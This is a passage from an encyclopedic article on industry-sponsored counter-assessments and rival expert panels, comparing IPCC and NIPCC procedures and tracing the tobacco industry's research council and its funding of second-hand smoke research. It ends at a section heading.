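# Industry-Sponsored Counter-Assessments and Rival Expert Panels

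## What official scientific assessments are and how rivals imitate them

Two long reports on the physical science of climate change came out two weeks apart in September 2013. The later one came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed climate science since 1988. It concluded that human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century (PreventionWeb, 2013). The earlier one came from the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), a group of sceptics. The Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank in Chicago, publishes the group's reports. The NIPCC report forecast modest warming and no net harm. That December, its editors told a committee of the UK Parliament that policymakers had a responsibility to know the arguments of both the IPCC's "Green Team" and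 their own "Red Team" (*Written evidence submitted by the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change*).

The two reports look much alike to a reader who does not work on climate. Each runs to about a thousand pages or more, cites thousands of journal articles and includes a Summary for Policymakers. They differ in who commissioned them and under what rules. An official assessment, such as the IPCC's report, is a review of the evidence on a question that a public body commissions under published rules to inform policy. A counter-assessment is a review produced to contest an official assessment, usually in a similar format and with similar claims to authority. The experts who write or endorse it form a rival expert panel. Its sponsor is whoever pays for or commissions it, whether or not they are named in the review. These definitions do not imply that either side is right about the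 science.

Official assessments attract rivals because regulators rely on them, which gives opponents of a regulation a reason to challenge the assessments behind it. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and regulation of these gases under the Clean Air Act depends on that finding. Replying to public comments in *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases*, the agency explained that it had developed no new science and had relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the US National Research Council and the federal government's climate research programme.

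### How the IPCC makes a report

Hardly any policymaker can check the 9,200 publications that the IPCC's 2013 report cites. Those who trust the report do so largely because of how it was produced, a process that begins with a public mandate. According to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, membership is open to countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, and the Panel takes all its major decisions in plenary session. An appendix to those principles, IPCC (2013), sets out the stages of preparing a report.

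A report starts with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the Panel's elected officers nominate the participants, who draft an outline. Under the rules, participants should represent a range of views and include people from user groups as well as scientists. The Panel then decides whether to produce the report and sets its outline, timetable and budget, so governments settle the questions it will address before anyone writes it.

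Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The bureau of the working group, its elected steering committee, chooses from these nominees and may add experts whose publications it knows. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, gender balance and a mix of new and experienced authors, and then report to the Panel on how far it succeeded. For the 2013 report, the bureau chose 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from more than 1,000 nominations from 63 countries, according to IPCC's *Working Group I Fact Sheet* (2014). The lead authors brought in more than 600 others to contribute particular pieces.

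These people assess what others have published and do no new research for the report, a point the Panel stressed in a statement summarised by IISD, an institute that covers environmental negotiations. They give priority to peer-reviewed work, may use reports from governments or industry if they check the quality, and may not use blogs or broadcasts. They must set out dissenting views with significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. The EPA gave this breadth as one reason for relying on assessments, because it wanted to avoid leaning too heavily on individual studies.

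Two rounds of review follow. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and experts and governments review the second. Specialists the bureau did not select as authors can still register as reviewers, as Hicks and Ward explain in a guide to the process. In the first round, 659 experts sent 21,400 comments, and in the second, 800 experts and 26 governments sent 31,422. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the material they oversee. They make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies, and they report on this in writing.

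Governments carry out the last stage. In 2013, 32 of them sent 1,855 further comments on the draft Summary for Policymakers, and from 23 to 27 September the Panel met in Stockholm to go through it line by line. The IPCC calls this "approval". The chapters receive only "acceptance", which means that governments agree the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without debating each line. The cover must carry a notice that they have not approved the text in detail. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. The rules also provide for consulting the senior authors at the session to keep the summary consistent with the chapters.

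Line-by-line approval is the part of the procedure most open to attack, because it gives governments influence over the wording. The NIPCC editors complained that a sentence in the June draft, on the failure of climate models to reproduce the recent slowdown in warming, was missing from the final summary. The final text they quote still includes a milder version of the point, that simulated and observed trends differed over periods as short as 10 to 15 years. People can reasonably disagree about whether this change tidied the wording or diluted it.

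When the full report came out in January 2014, the IPCC (2014) also put online the first and second drafts, the comments on them, the authors' replies and the review editors' reports. An outsider can look up an objection and see what the authors did with it. Anyone who later finds a factual mistake can report it to the secretariat. If the authors deny the mistake and a first group of reviewers cannot get them to agree on a correction, an independent committee of at least three experts considers the matter. This protocol covers errors that the authors could have avoided at the time, but not differences of opinion or newer findings. The whole process, from the selection of authors in May 2010 to the Stockholm session, took more than three years.

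### Research, review and attack

Arguments about industry and science tend to conflate three activities: funding new research, reviewing existing research, and attacking the official authors or their procedure. One sponsor may pay for all three, but each requires different checks.

A sponsor that funds new research pays for experiments or measurements, and the results may well be sound. The sponsor influences which questions the scientists study and which results reach the public. Other scientists can test the findings by repeating the work.

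A sponsor that funds a review is paying for a judgement about other people's work. The review can mislead even if every study in it is genuine, because its authors decide which studies to include and how much weight to give them. Checking it requires searching the literature for what was left out. The NIPCC editors said that their 2013 volume quoted from almost 4,000 peer-reviewed articles whose findings, in their view, weaken or conflict with major IPCC claims. Readers can't tell from that figure how many other articles support the IPCC's claims, or whether the scientists who wrote the quoted articles would accept the editors' reading of them.

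Critics can attack an assessment's authors or procedure without addressing its evidence. They question the scientists' motives, the openness of the review or how the authors reached agreement. Cook (2020), a survey of research on climate misinformation, cites Van Rensburg's argument that this "process scepticism" deserves its own category. It also cites Boussalis and Coan's analysis of articles from conservative think tanks, in which scientific integrity was a prominent topic. Such attacks are easy to make because they need no rival explanation of the warming, but they can also be correct. After a review of its processes, the Panel revised its procedures at a session in Kampala, and the decisions in IPCC (2011) cover the transparency and quality of expert review, among other things. A complaint about procedure can be judged by comparing it with the rules and the records.

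One document can mix these activities. In their evidence to Parliament, the NIPCC editors disputed model projections of ocean temperature, which anyone can compare with measurements. They also likened the IPCC's confidence ratings to "a show of hands around a discussion table", and claimed that the IPCC takes no advice from scientists who are critical of its methods or main conclusions. That last claim is too strong, because critics can register as reviewers and IPCC authors have to reply to them. But reviewers have less power than authors, because the lead authors decide what to do with each comment.

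### What a rival can copy

Appearance is the easiest part of an official assessment to imitate. In 2012 the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, prepared an "addendum" to a 2009 US government report on the effects of climate change. According to Scientific American's *Fake Addendum by Contrarian Group Tries to Undo U.S. Government Climate Report*, the two documents had virtually identical cover art, tables of contents, chapter heads, fonts and footnotes.

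Rivals can copy names just as easily. The volume on biological impacts in NIPCC's *Climate Change Reconsidered II* has its own "Summary for Policymakers". Governments debate and approve the IPCC's summaries of that name line by line. The NIPCC says it has no formal attachment to any government, so its summary uses the title without that approval.

Imitating an assessment's length and credentials takes more work, but it doesn't require the sponsor to concede anything. The final draft of the IPCC's report had 2,014 pages, according to an IPCC question-and-answer sheet (2013), while the rival volume had about 1,000. The NIPCC editors put their team at nearly 50 scientists from 15 countries, a total that combines authors, contributors and reviewers. The IPCC gives a separate figure for each role, including 1,089 expert reviewers, but a reader of the NIPCC's total cannot tell how many people wrote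 the text and how many reviewed it.

Experts can copy the format of an official assessment in good faith. In 2025, more than 85 climate experts answered a US Energy Department report with a 434-page review in the style of the IPCC, according to The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025). Policymakers know how to use a document in that format, which is a good reason to adopt it.

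The features of official assessments that are hard for a sponsor to copy are those that take away its control. They need not be expensive, but they can keep the sponsor from getting the conclusion it wanted. Open review with published replies puts opponents' criticisms on the record, where everyone can see a weak answer. Balanced membership brings in people who may refuse to sign. Disclosure lets readers discount what they read. The National Research Council has strict rules, which the EPA quotes, for screening committee members for conflicts of interest. It defines a conflict as an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. The council bars anyone who has a relevant conflict, except in rare cases where it judges the conflict unavoidable and promptly makes it public.

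These features mattered when several commenters asked the EPA to base its 2009 finding on that year's NIPCC volume. The agency refused because it could find no procedure for selecting authors and no evidence of an open public or expert review. A rival could partly imitate these safeguards by using friendly reviewers or putting a lone dissenter on the panel. The NIPCC editors called their 2013 volume peer-reviewed and noted that their research reviews had been online since 2011 for the IPCC to consider, but posting the reviews did not oblige their authors to respond to anyone.

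### Five questions for each case

Besides addressing procedure, the EPA examined the NIPCC volume and its references and replied to the scientific arguments. This was the right approach, because a sponsor's interest does not by itself make a conclusion false. A manufacturer may know more about its product than anyone else, and the IPCC rules accept that industry reports can contain crucial information. Governments have interests too. An interest is a reason to check a conclusion more carefully. Five questions can guide that check, and their answers help distinguish honest dissent from a manufactured rival.

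What readers learn about who funded a rival panel can depend on which document they read. The NIPCC's written evidence to Parliament rules out government sponsorship and mentions the Heartland Institute as a publisher, but it would not have told a member of Parliament who paid for the panel. The panel's summary of its next volume refers to NIPCC's "three sponsoring organizations". A critical article in The Conversation, *Adversaries, zombies and NIPCC climate pseudoscience*, says that Heartland funded the panel and counts fossil fuel companies among Heartland's backers. In other cases, information about who paid and who knew comes out years later through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents.

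A sponsor that picks panel members whose views it already knows may never need to edit their report. In that case, the panel's freedom to write the report independently is weaker evidence of impartiality than it sounds.

Readers can identify what evidence the review left out by comparing it with the studies available when it was written. An omission matters most when the missing work would have changed the conclusion.

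A counter-assessment may be written for scientists, regulators, judges or newspaper readers, and it can succeed with one group without persuading the others. For example, a volume that few climate scientists take seriously can still be useful at a hearing.

After a counter-assessment appears, a regulator may drop the rule, postpone it or proceed as planned. A delay does not by itself show that the counter-assessment caused it, because the sponsor was often lobbying, suing and advertising at the same time.

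## The tobacco industry's research council, 1954–1998

In the oldest of the six cases, the sponsors were openly named from the start. On 4 January 1954, American cigarette makers published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. It reached an estimated 43 million people, according to *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on the industry-monitoring website Tobacco Tactics. The companies announced that they were setting up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee and would pay for research on smoking and health. The committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, spent more than $300 million, and much of the research it funded was good. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had also used the council to deceive the public.

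### Hill & Knowlton's advice

By the end of 1953, researchers had published at least five epidemiological studies of smoking and lung cancer, and others had identified carcinogens in tobacco smoke. In mid-December the heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country. According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, an extract from his 2007 history of smoking, John Hill and his staff considered personal attacks on the researchers and blanket assurances of safety, but dismissed both as shortsighted. They also doubted that advertising could restore confidence, since everyone knows that advertisers have something to sell. Scientists, unlike the companies, had a reputation for being disinterested. The firm concluded that the industry had to take control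 of the science as well as the press coverage, and Hill had his staff look for scientists who doubted the link with cancer.

The Frank Statement was an advertisement in which the tobacco companies claimed that recent studies pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. They added that the statistics against cigarettes could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. The companies also promised research. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would lead it, with advice from a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

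It is not obvious how far these claims misled readers in January 1954. When the federal government later sued the companies, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* asked the court to find that science had established the link between smoking and lung cancer by the early 1950s. Judge Gladys Kessler instead found, in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. An independent sceptic could therefore have signed the sentence about disagreement in good faith. But Kessler also found that the companies recognised the link in internal documents in the 1950s while denying it in public.

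In 1954 the committee also produced a booklet of sceptical quotations, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*. It sent the booklet to 176,800 American doctors, and another 15,000 copies to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress. These figures come from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, as quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on climate denial. The booklet was an early counter-assessment, although the United States had no official assessment of smoking yet and the booklet contested individual studies instead. Even if every quotation was accurate, a doctor could not tell how many scientists the compilers had left out. Hill & Knowlton helped a writer, Donald Cooley, with a magazine article, "Smoke Without Fear", and distributed more than 350,000 reprints to journalists.

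### Little and his advisers

The committee's office in the Empire State Building was one floor below Hill & Knowlton's, and a member of the firm's staff served as the committee's executive director. The scientists were nonetheless real scientists, many of them distinguished. The fullest case for them is in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, McAllister's testimony for the companies in the government's lawsuit. He was a biochemist who worked at the council for 21 years and directed its science in the 1990s.

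Clarence Cook Little was the scientific director from 1954 until his death in 1971. He had been president of two universities, had founded the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which became the world's largest supplier of laboratory animals, and had managed the organisation that is now the American Cancer Society. The organisers picked the scientific advisory board before the director. According to McAllister, the board unanimously chose Little, who was one of its members, after he had left for another meeting.

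Little's doubts about cigarettes suited the sponsors, who did not need to dictate his opinions or those of William Rienhoff, a well-known lung surgeon on the original board. Little, who had made his name by studying heredity in cancer, argued in "Smoke Without Fear" that if inhaling smoke were certain to cause cancer, everyone would have developed it by then. Rienhoff told the Washington Post in 1954 that he did not believe smoking had anything to do with lung cancer.

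Little's standing also meant that the press reported his replies whenever officials spoke. In July 1957 the Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, announced that a study group had appraised eighteen independent studies and found lung cancer much more frequent among cigarette smokers. The New York Times printed a reply from Little, who called for more research into air pollution and other factors. Readers saw the government's chief doctor and the industry's chief scientist side by side, and could not easily tell that Burney was summarising a body of evidence while Little was asking for more.

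The council had no laboratory. It gave most of its money to university and hospital scientists as ordinary grants, using an award procedure similar to a public agency's. In the 1990s three board members read each preliminary application. Two members wrote detailed reviews of each full application, and the whole board then discussed it and scored it from 1 to 5 by secret ballot. The scientific director made the final decision, normally following the board's ranking. Forty-three people served on the board over the years, none of them a current or former tobacco company employee. In 1998 a third of its fifteen members belonged to the National Academy of Sciences.

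Between 1954 and 1999 the council awarded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 investigators at some 300 institutions. Total funding, including contracts, conferences and fellowships, was about $317 million. McAllister counted at least 6,400 publications, the vast majority in peer-reviewed journals. A $120,000 grant in 1984 supported work on cancer genes by Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize. The Surgeon General's reports from 1966 to 1994 cited hundreds of articles from research the council had funded.

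### How sound research kept the question open

In 1959 Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. All six are reasonable subjects for cancer research. An inherited trait that makes lung cancer more likely, for example, may help to explain why one smoker falls ill and another doesn't, but it gives neither of them a reason to think that smoking is safe, because a disease can have several causes. The industry's spokesmen treated these causes as alternatives to smoking, so that each new candidate seemed to weaken the case against cigarettes.

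There was already evidence against some of these candidates. Air pollution was a favourite, but Wynder and Cornfield had reported in 1953 that living in a city rather than the country made no difference to doctors' cancer rates. The surgeon Alton Ochsner added that pollution could not explain why men and women had such different rates. Mentioning a genuine study of pollution while leaving out this evidence is known as selective sharing, and a spokesman could do it without saying anything false.

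The industry also used its spending as an argument. It publicised how much it had given to research, then pointed out that there was still no conclusive proof. By that reasoning, a larger budget makes the question look more open, whatever the scientists are studying. Addison Yeaman, a tobacco company lawyer who became the council's chairman, described another benefit in 1975. He said he had attended a two-day conference without understanding a word, but he judged the discussion relevant to the industry's problems and noticed that the scientists conducted it "in an air of complete respect for their host".

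Robert Hockett, one of the council's senior staff, came to the tobacco committee in 1954 from the Sugar Research Foundation, where he had been scientific director. The sugar industry had a similar approach. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) quotes the foundation's annual report for 1950, which gave the aim of its dental research as controlling tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". Such research might well have produced something useful for teeth, but it would also have kept attention away from eating less sugar.

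People in the tobacco industry knew that little of the council's work concerned cigarettes. A 1958 document from Liggett & Myers, a cigarette company that had not helped found the committee, described almost all the projects as "not related directly to smoking and lung cancer". According to Tobacco Tactics, Covington & Burling, a law firm that advised the industry, wrote in 1963 that most of the research was broad and basic and was not meant to test the case against cigarettes. In 1994 the council's chairman, James Glenn, told a congressional subcommittee that no more than 10 per cent of its grants were related to smoking or tobacco.

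In response, McAllister testified that Glenn was referring to experiments that used tobacco smoke and to studies comparing smokers with non-smokers, work that others had done decades earlier. He said basic research on how cells become cancerous was relevant because it could explain how smoking-related diseases develop. The council had also spent nearly $12 million on contracts with a commercial laboratory that exposed mice to cigarette smoke between about 1970 and 1981. John Craighead, a pathologist who left the board in 1977, later testified that he had resigned because the council paid too little attention to tobacco itself. His letters at the time mentioned only other commitments, and he later asked to come back.

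This is a reasonable defence of the scientists, and its points about Craighead cast real doubt on a hostile witness. It is a weaker defence of the sponsors, because by 1964 the public needed to know whether smoking caused lung cancer, and the answer did not depend on finding the mechanism. The council also could not fund comparisons of the health effects of different brands or studies of cigarette design. McAllister attributed this restriction to antitrust law, the rules against competitors acting together. Whatever the reason, it prevented the council from funding research that could have shown smokers which products were worse.

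McAllister's best evidence of the council's independence is that he found no sign the companies ever told it how to run its grants, even though executives and company scientists complained in the 1970s that the research was not helpful enough and proposed to redirect it. But the companies may have had little reason to interfere, since the programme was already giving them prestige and an argument for waiting. McAllister also acknowledged an exception. In 1978 the council's directors authorised its lawyers to check that projects were within its legal limits, and for several years lawyers who also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some of the applications.

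### The special projects

Alongside its ordinary grants, the council handled the money for special projects, which the advisory board never reviewed. The council's records list 120 of these projects, involving 69 researchers and about $18 million in funding, from about 1966 until the last payment in 1990.

A handwritten note in the council's files describes how projects outside its ordinary programme were approved. Someone identified as "X" brought a proposal and its cost to the council, and the scientific director appraised it. If he approved, X took it to the participating companies' general counsel (their chief lawyers). The researcher formally applied only after the lawyers had agreed. In the ordinary programme, scientists applied and other scientists ranked the applications.

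The lawyers' role matters because the companies were defending lawsuits. Kessler placed the special projects under the heading of joint research that executives and lawyers directed, next to a section on "witness development". The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the companies often paid the same scientist through several sources. A lawyer looking for an expert witness wants research that will help in court, and has no professional duty to fund work that would help the other side. The choice of projects is therefore a poor guide to the evidence as a whole, though this does not make any particular result wrong.

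The council left the special projects out of its annual reports, press releases and published totals, so McAllister's figures of 1,335 grants and $317 million exclude them. He defended the separation on the grounds that the money came through a different channel, that the board knew from December 1965 that the projects were planned, and that the council told researchers to credit each one as a "Special Project" to avoid confusion with the grants. Some researchers did so, while others changed the wording or did not mention the council at all. An ordinary reader would have learned nothing about the lawyers even from the correct credit line. The projects drew wider attention in 1992, when a judge in another tobacco case discussed them in an opinion. The council did not give Congress a full list until September 1994.

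### Kessler's ruling

In August 2006 Kessler held the companies liable under the federal racketeering law. She called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" that used the premise of independent research to deny the harms of smoking and reassure the public. She upheld the government's fraud allegations in most but not all areas. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her finding that different defendants had at different times suppressed, concealed and terminated research and destroyed documents to maintain their public positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation.

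The companies said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. In May 2009 an appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability and almost all of Kessler's remedies, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

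Kessler's conclusion and most of McAllister's testimony can both be true. McAllister was mainly answering the charge that the companies told the scientists what to study and publish, and his evidence is strong for the ordinary grants. Kessler was judging how the companies used the council. Even a fair grant programme can lend credibility to statements that its sponsors know to be false, and it lends more credibility if it is fairer. McAllister himself said that the companies "in effect owned CTR" and could have closed it whenever they liked.

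### Answering the Surgeon General

In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee published its report on smoking and health, which in Kessler's view represented a scientific consensus that smoking causes disease. From then on, anyone who claimed that the experts disagreed had to explain away an official panel's formal review.

The industry kept to its position. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the companies stepped up their publicity before the report came out and immediately afterwards. The Tobacco Institute, their public relations and lobbying organisation, did much of this work, while the council went on funding research. Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the institute, described nearly twenty years of a "holding strategy" in a 1972 memorandum to its president. In a passage reproduced by SourceWatch, he wrote that the strategy included "creating doubt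 about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging scientific research as the only way to settle the question. The memo is unusually direct evidence of intent, because Panzer was describing the strategy to a colleague who did not need persuading.

In 1979, fifteen years after the first report, the Surgeon General issued another large review, *Smoking and Health*. The Tobacco Institute published a counter-assessment that year, *Smoking and Health, 1964–1979: The Continuing Controversy*. The Institute borrowed the official title and covered the years since the first report, but in its subtitle it took for granted that scientists were still divided, which was the point in dispute.

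In 1982 the council's scientific director, Sheldon Sommers, told a House subcommittee that lung cancer "remains a biological mystery", according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Boy Who Cried Vape* (2024). Sommers was a research pathologist who had taught at Columbia and Harvard. He was right in one sense, since much about how cells become cancerous was still unknown. But it is possible to know that smoking causes lung cancer without fully understanding how, and a legislator could easily take his remark as doubt that smoking causes it.

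### What the council achieved

The companies had good reason to be satisfied with the public's response. A poll two years after the 1954 booklet found no noticeable alarm among the press or the public. In 1962 Hill & Knowlton told its staff that Americans had smoked 488 billion cigarettes in the latest year, up from 369 billion in 1954, and that consumption per adult had risen by a fifth, to 4,025. The firm had an interest in taking the credit, and starting from 1954 made the increase look larger because sales had just fallen. Annual production had already doubled between 1941 and 1952, to 434.5 billion. The health evidence of 1953 and 1954 did not stop the market from growing, but the growth after 1954 may owe as much to advertising, addiction and the resumption of an older trend as to anything the council did.

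Little probably had more effect on journalists than on medical organisations. Waldemar Kaempffert, the science writer of the New York Times, conceded in August 1954 that many people would doubt the impartiality of experts on the industry's payroll, but assured readers that Little, as a geneticist, had "the courage to face facts". The American Cancer Society accused the committee in 1958 of misleading the public. In 1986 the head of the National Cancer Institute told one of his scientists to leave the council's board, objecting that the council could benefit the tobacco industry. Individual researchers kept applying for grants, though, and several dozen asked about them even after the council had closed. The council seems to have kept the goodwill of many scientists who wanted its money long after the leading cancer organisations had rejected the industry's case.

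Congress heard eminent witnesses supplied by the industry for decades after 1964. Legislators still voted in 1965 to put health warnings on cigarette packets, so the industry's claim that the science was unsettled did not prevent all regulation. It is hard to say how much stronger the law would have been without the council, because the companies also lobbied and tobacco-growing states had their own reasons to resist.

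The research programme helped the companies in court because they could tell juries that they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars looking for answers and that leading scientists had taken part. The special projects could also supply experts. But the council also generated files that eventually came out through discovery, and by 2005 more than 1.6 million pages of its documents were available online. In 1998 the state of Minnesota took the council and several companies to trial, and the companies settled before a verdict.

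### Closure and a possible successor

The Minnesota settlement of May 1998 required the companies to dissolve the council, which formally ended on 6 November. Later that year the Master Settlement Agreement between the companies and 46 states also required them to dissolve it, along with the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, an industry-funded body that worked on second-hand smoke. The council paid its last grant money in March 1999.

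Kessler's order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, bars the companies it covers from "reconstituting the form or function" of any of the three bodies, although they may still lobby as the Tobacco Institute had done. The word "function" makes this broader than a ban on reviving an old name. The question of how far the ban reaches arose in September 2017, when Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new non-profit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Derek Yach, a former World Health Organization executive, headed the foundation, and the company was its only contributor, according to Fortune's *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight* (2017).

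Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) point out in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* that the US litigation did not bind Philip Morris International. They collected more than 700 items by or about the foundation over four years and compared its activities with a list of methods that companies have used to influence science. They concluded that the foundation was a scientific lobby group much like the bodies that had closed in the 1990s. The foundation described itself as independent and free from the control or influence of any third party.

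The documents support some of the critics' claims. The original 2018 pledge agreement made funding conditional on a focus on "tobacco harm reduction", meaning products such as e-cigarettes that are supposed to be less dangerous than smoking. It described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. The 2020 version changed this to "free from improper influence" and stated that the foundation could exchange information with its donor. Legg and colleagues also found that on one publishing platform, where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation had invited one of its grantees, who gave a wholly positive review and did not disclose the connection. All nine papers in a journal's special issue were by the foundation's staff or grantees, and the publisher later attached an expression of concern to each.

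Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Two of the three researchers had developed the list of methods themselves, and they applied it only to the foundation's output. Some items on the list, such as research that favours reducing harm over reducing use, would also fit an independent scientist who believes that e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. The council helped to sustain doubt that cigarettes cause disease, whereas the foundation's declared purpose is to end smoking. The foundation resembles the council more closely in its dependence on one industry and in its choice of questions, since it studies harm reduction and its donor has products to sell in that field.

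In September 2023 the foundation announced that the pledge agreement was ending, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. Philip Morris International made a final payment of $140 million late that year, and in May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. Richardson (2024), the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, said that a new name could not change who had created it. That November UICC, a cancer-control federation, claimed in *Philip Morris-funded foundation changes name but maintains pro-tobacco agenda* (2024) that the company was still providing substantial funding. This seems inconsistent with a final payment in 2023. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* more accurately describes the organisation as living mostly on investments built up with the company's money. Its 2024 tax return showed no large new donor, according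 to *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025), a briefing by the industry watchdog STOP, and by June 2025 its chief executive had suddenly left.

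## Tobacco-funded reviews of second-hand smoke

The cigarette companies founded their research council to deal with the question of whether smoking harms smokers. By the 1980s they also faced the question of whether it harms the people who live and work beside smokers, which threatened their sales more directly. A government that believes smoke harms bystanders has a reason to ban smoking in offices and restaurants, and workplace bans cut the daily consumption of those who keep smoking by more than 20 per cent. In 1978 the polling firm Roper warned the Tobacco Institute that passive smoking was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. Roper's proposed remedy, quoted in Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, was "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking does no harm.

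### Why the companies needed reviews

Laboratory work was unlikely to supply that evidence. Philip Morris had bought a research facility in Germany in 1970, and scientists there found that the smoke rising from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The company did not publish the result.

The public case against second-hand smoke depended mostly on comparisons of married couples. In 1981 researchers in Japan and Greece reported more lung cancer among non-smoking women whose husbands smoked. A third study that year, by Lawrence Garfinkel of the American Cancer Society, showed no statistically significant difference. John Rupp, a Covington & Burling lawyer who represented the Tobacco Institute, discussed all three studies in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of John P. Rupp*, rewriting many of the answers that government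 lawyers had drafted for him. He objected, accurately, that none of the researchers had set out to study second-hand smoke and that they had used marriage to a smoker as a stand-in for exposure.

Researchers express such results as a relative risk, the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The relative risk of lung cancer is above 10 for smokers and about 1.2 or 1.3 for non-smokers married to smokers. The effect on non-smokers is small enough that a small study can easily miss or exaggerate it. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke* (1997), a review in the British Medical Journal, covered 37 studies with 4,626 cases of lung cancer, an average of 125 cases each. With so few cases, one study may show a clear increase and another none, even if the true risk is the same in both places.

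The usual way to combine studies is a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Pooling the 37 studies this way gave an excess risk of 24 per cent. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 13 to 36 per cent.

Reviewers who pool studies of passive smoking have to make decisions that can change the result. Some women who say they have never smoked did smoke, and because smokers tend to marry smokers, this misclassification makes passive smoking look more dangerous than it is. In a 1986 analysis, correcting for it lowered the estimated increase in risk to 30 per cent. But people married to non-smokers also breathe other people's smoke, which hides part of the effect, and allowing for that raised the estimate to 53 per cent. A reviewer who made only the first correction would report a much smaller risk, even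 if they quoted every study accurately.

In 1986 the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences each reviewed the evidence and concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease, and in 1992 the EPA classified it as a human carcinogen. To contest these conclusions, the tobacco companies needed scientists who would read the same studies and judge them differently. Notes of a meeting of British tobacco companies in February 1988 describe a Philip Morris plan to set up teams of such scientists around the world. In each region, a coordinating scientist and American lawyers would organise experts to review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive". The plan put literature reviews first. The quoted phrase may be the note-taker's own.

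### The Center for Indoor Air Research

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and a Swedish tobacco company joined them in 1994. The centre awarded money in two ways. A science advisory board reviewed some applications, as at the older council, while the centre's directors, who were tobacco company executives, approved "special-reviewed" projects. Between 1989 and 1993 the centre awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by the board and $4.0 million to those approved by the executives.

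According to Bero, 70 per cent of the projects the scientists reviewed dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the executives' projects dealt with second-hand smoke. Most of the executives' projects also measured exposure rather than health effects, which suited the industry because it often argued that non-smokers breathe too little smoke to be harmed. In mid-1992 Michael Ogden, a chemist at Reynolds, proposed that the centre sponsor a nationwide survey of exposure. According to *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco*, he specifically intended to use it against any smoke-free workplace requirement from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

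Rupp, who was also the centre's lawyer, testified that its policy was to "let the chips fall where they may". He pointed out that a Tobacco Institute official had complained that the planned centre did not guarantee help with public affairs, and that the organisers had rejected most of the official's amendments. This is decent evidence that the centre was more than a publicity office. But Rupp had once written that it was a "credible and effective vehicle" for research needed to buttress the industry's position. Under questioning, he called that sentence badly formed and quoted his assurance, from the same letter, that the centre did not try to influence what its grantees published. He had also written, though, that the centre's value depended on the industry actively helping to identify projects.

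A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in at least one study that the centre funded. The study had concluded in 1992 that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses had cited it before numerous government agencies. Six of the centre's grantees testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position.

The centre closed under the 1998 settlement. Two years later Philip Morris opened an External Research Program with a similar structure, and three of its six advisory board members had previous ties to the centre.

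### The McGill symposium

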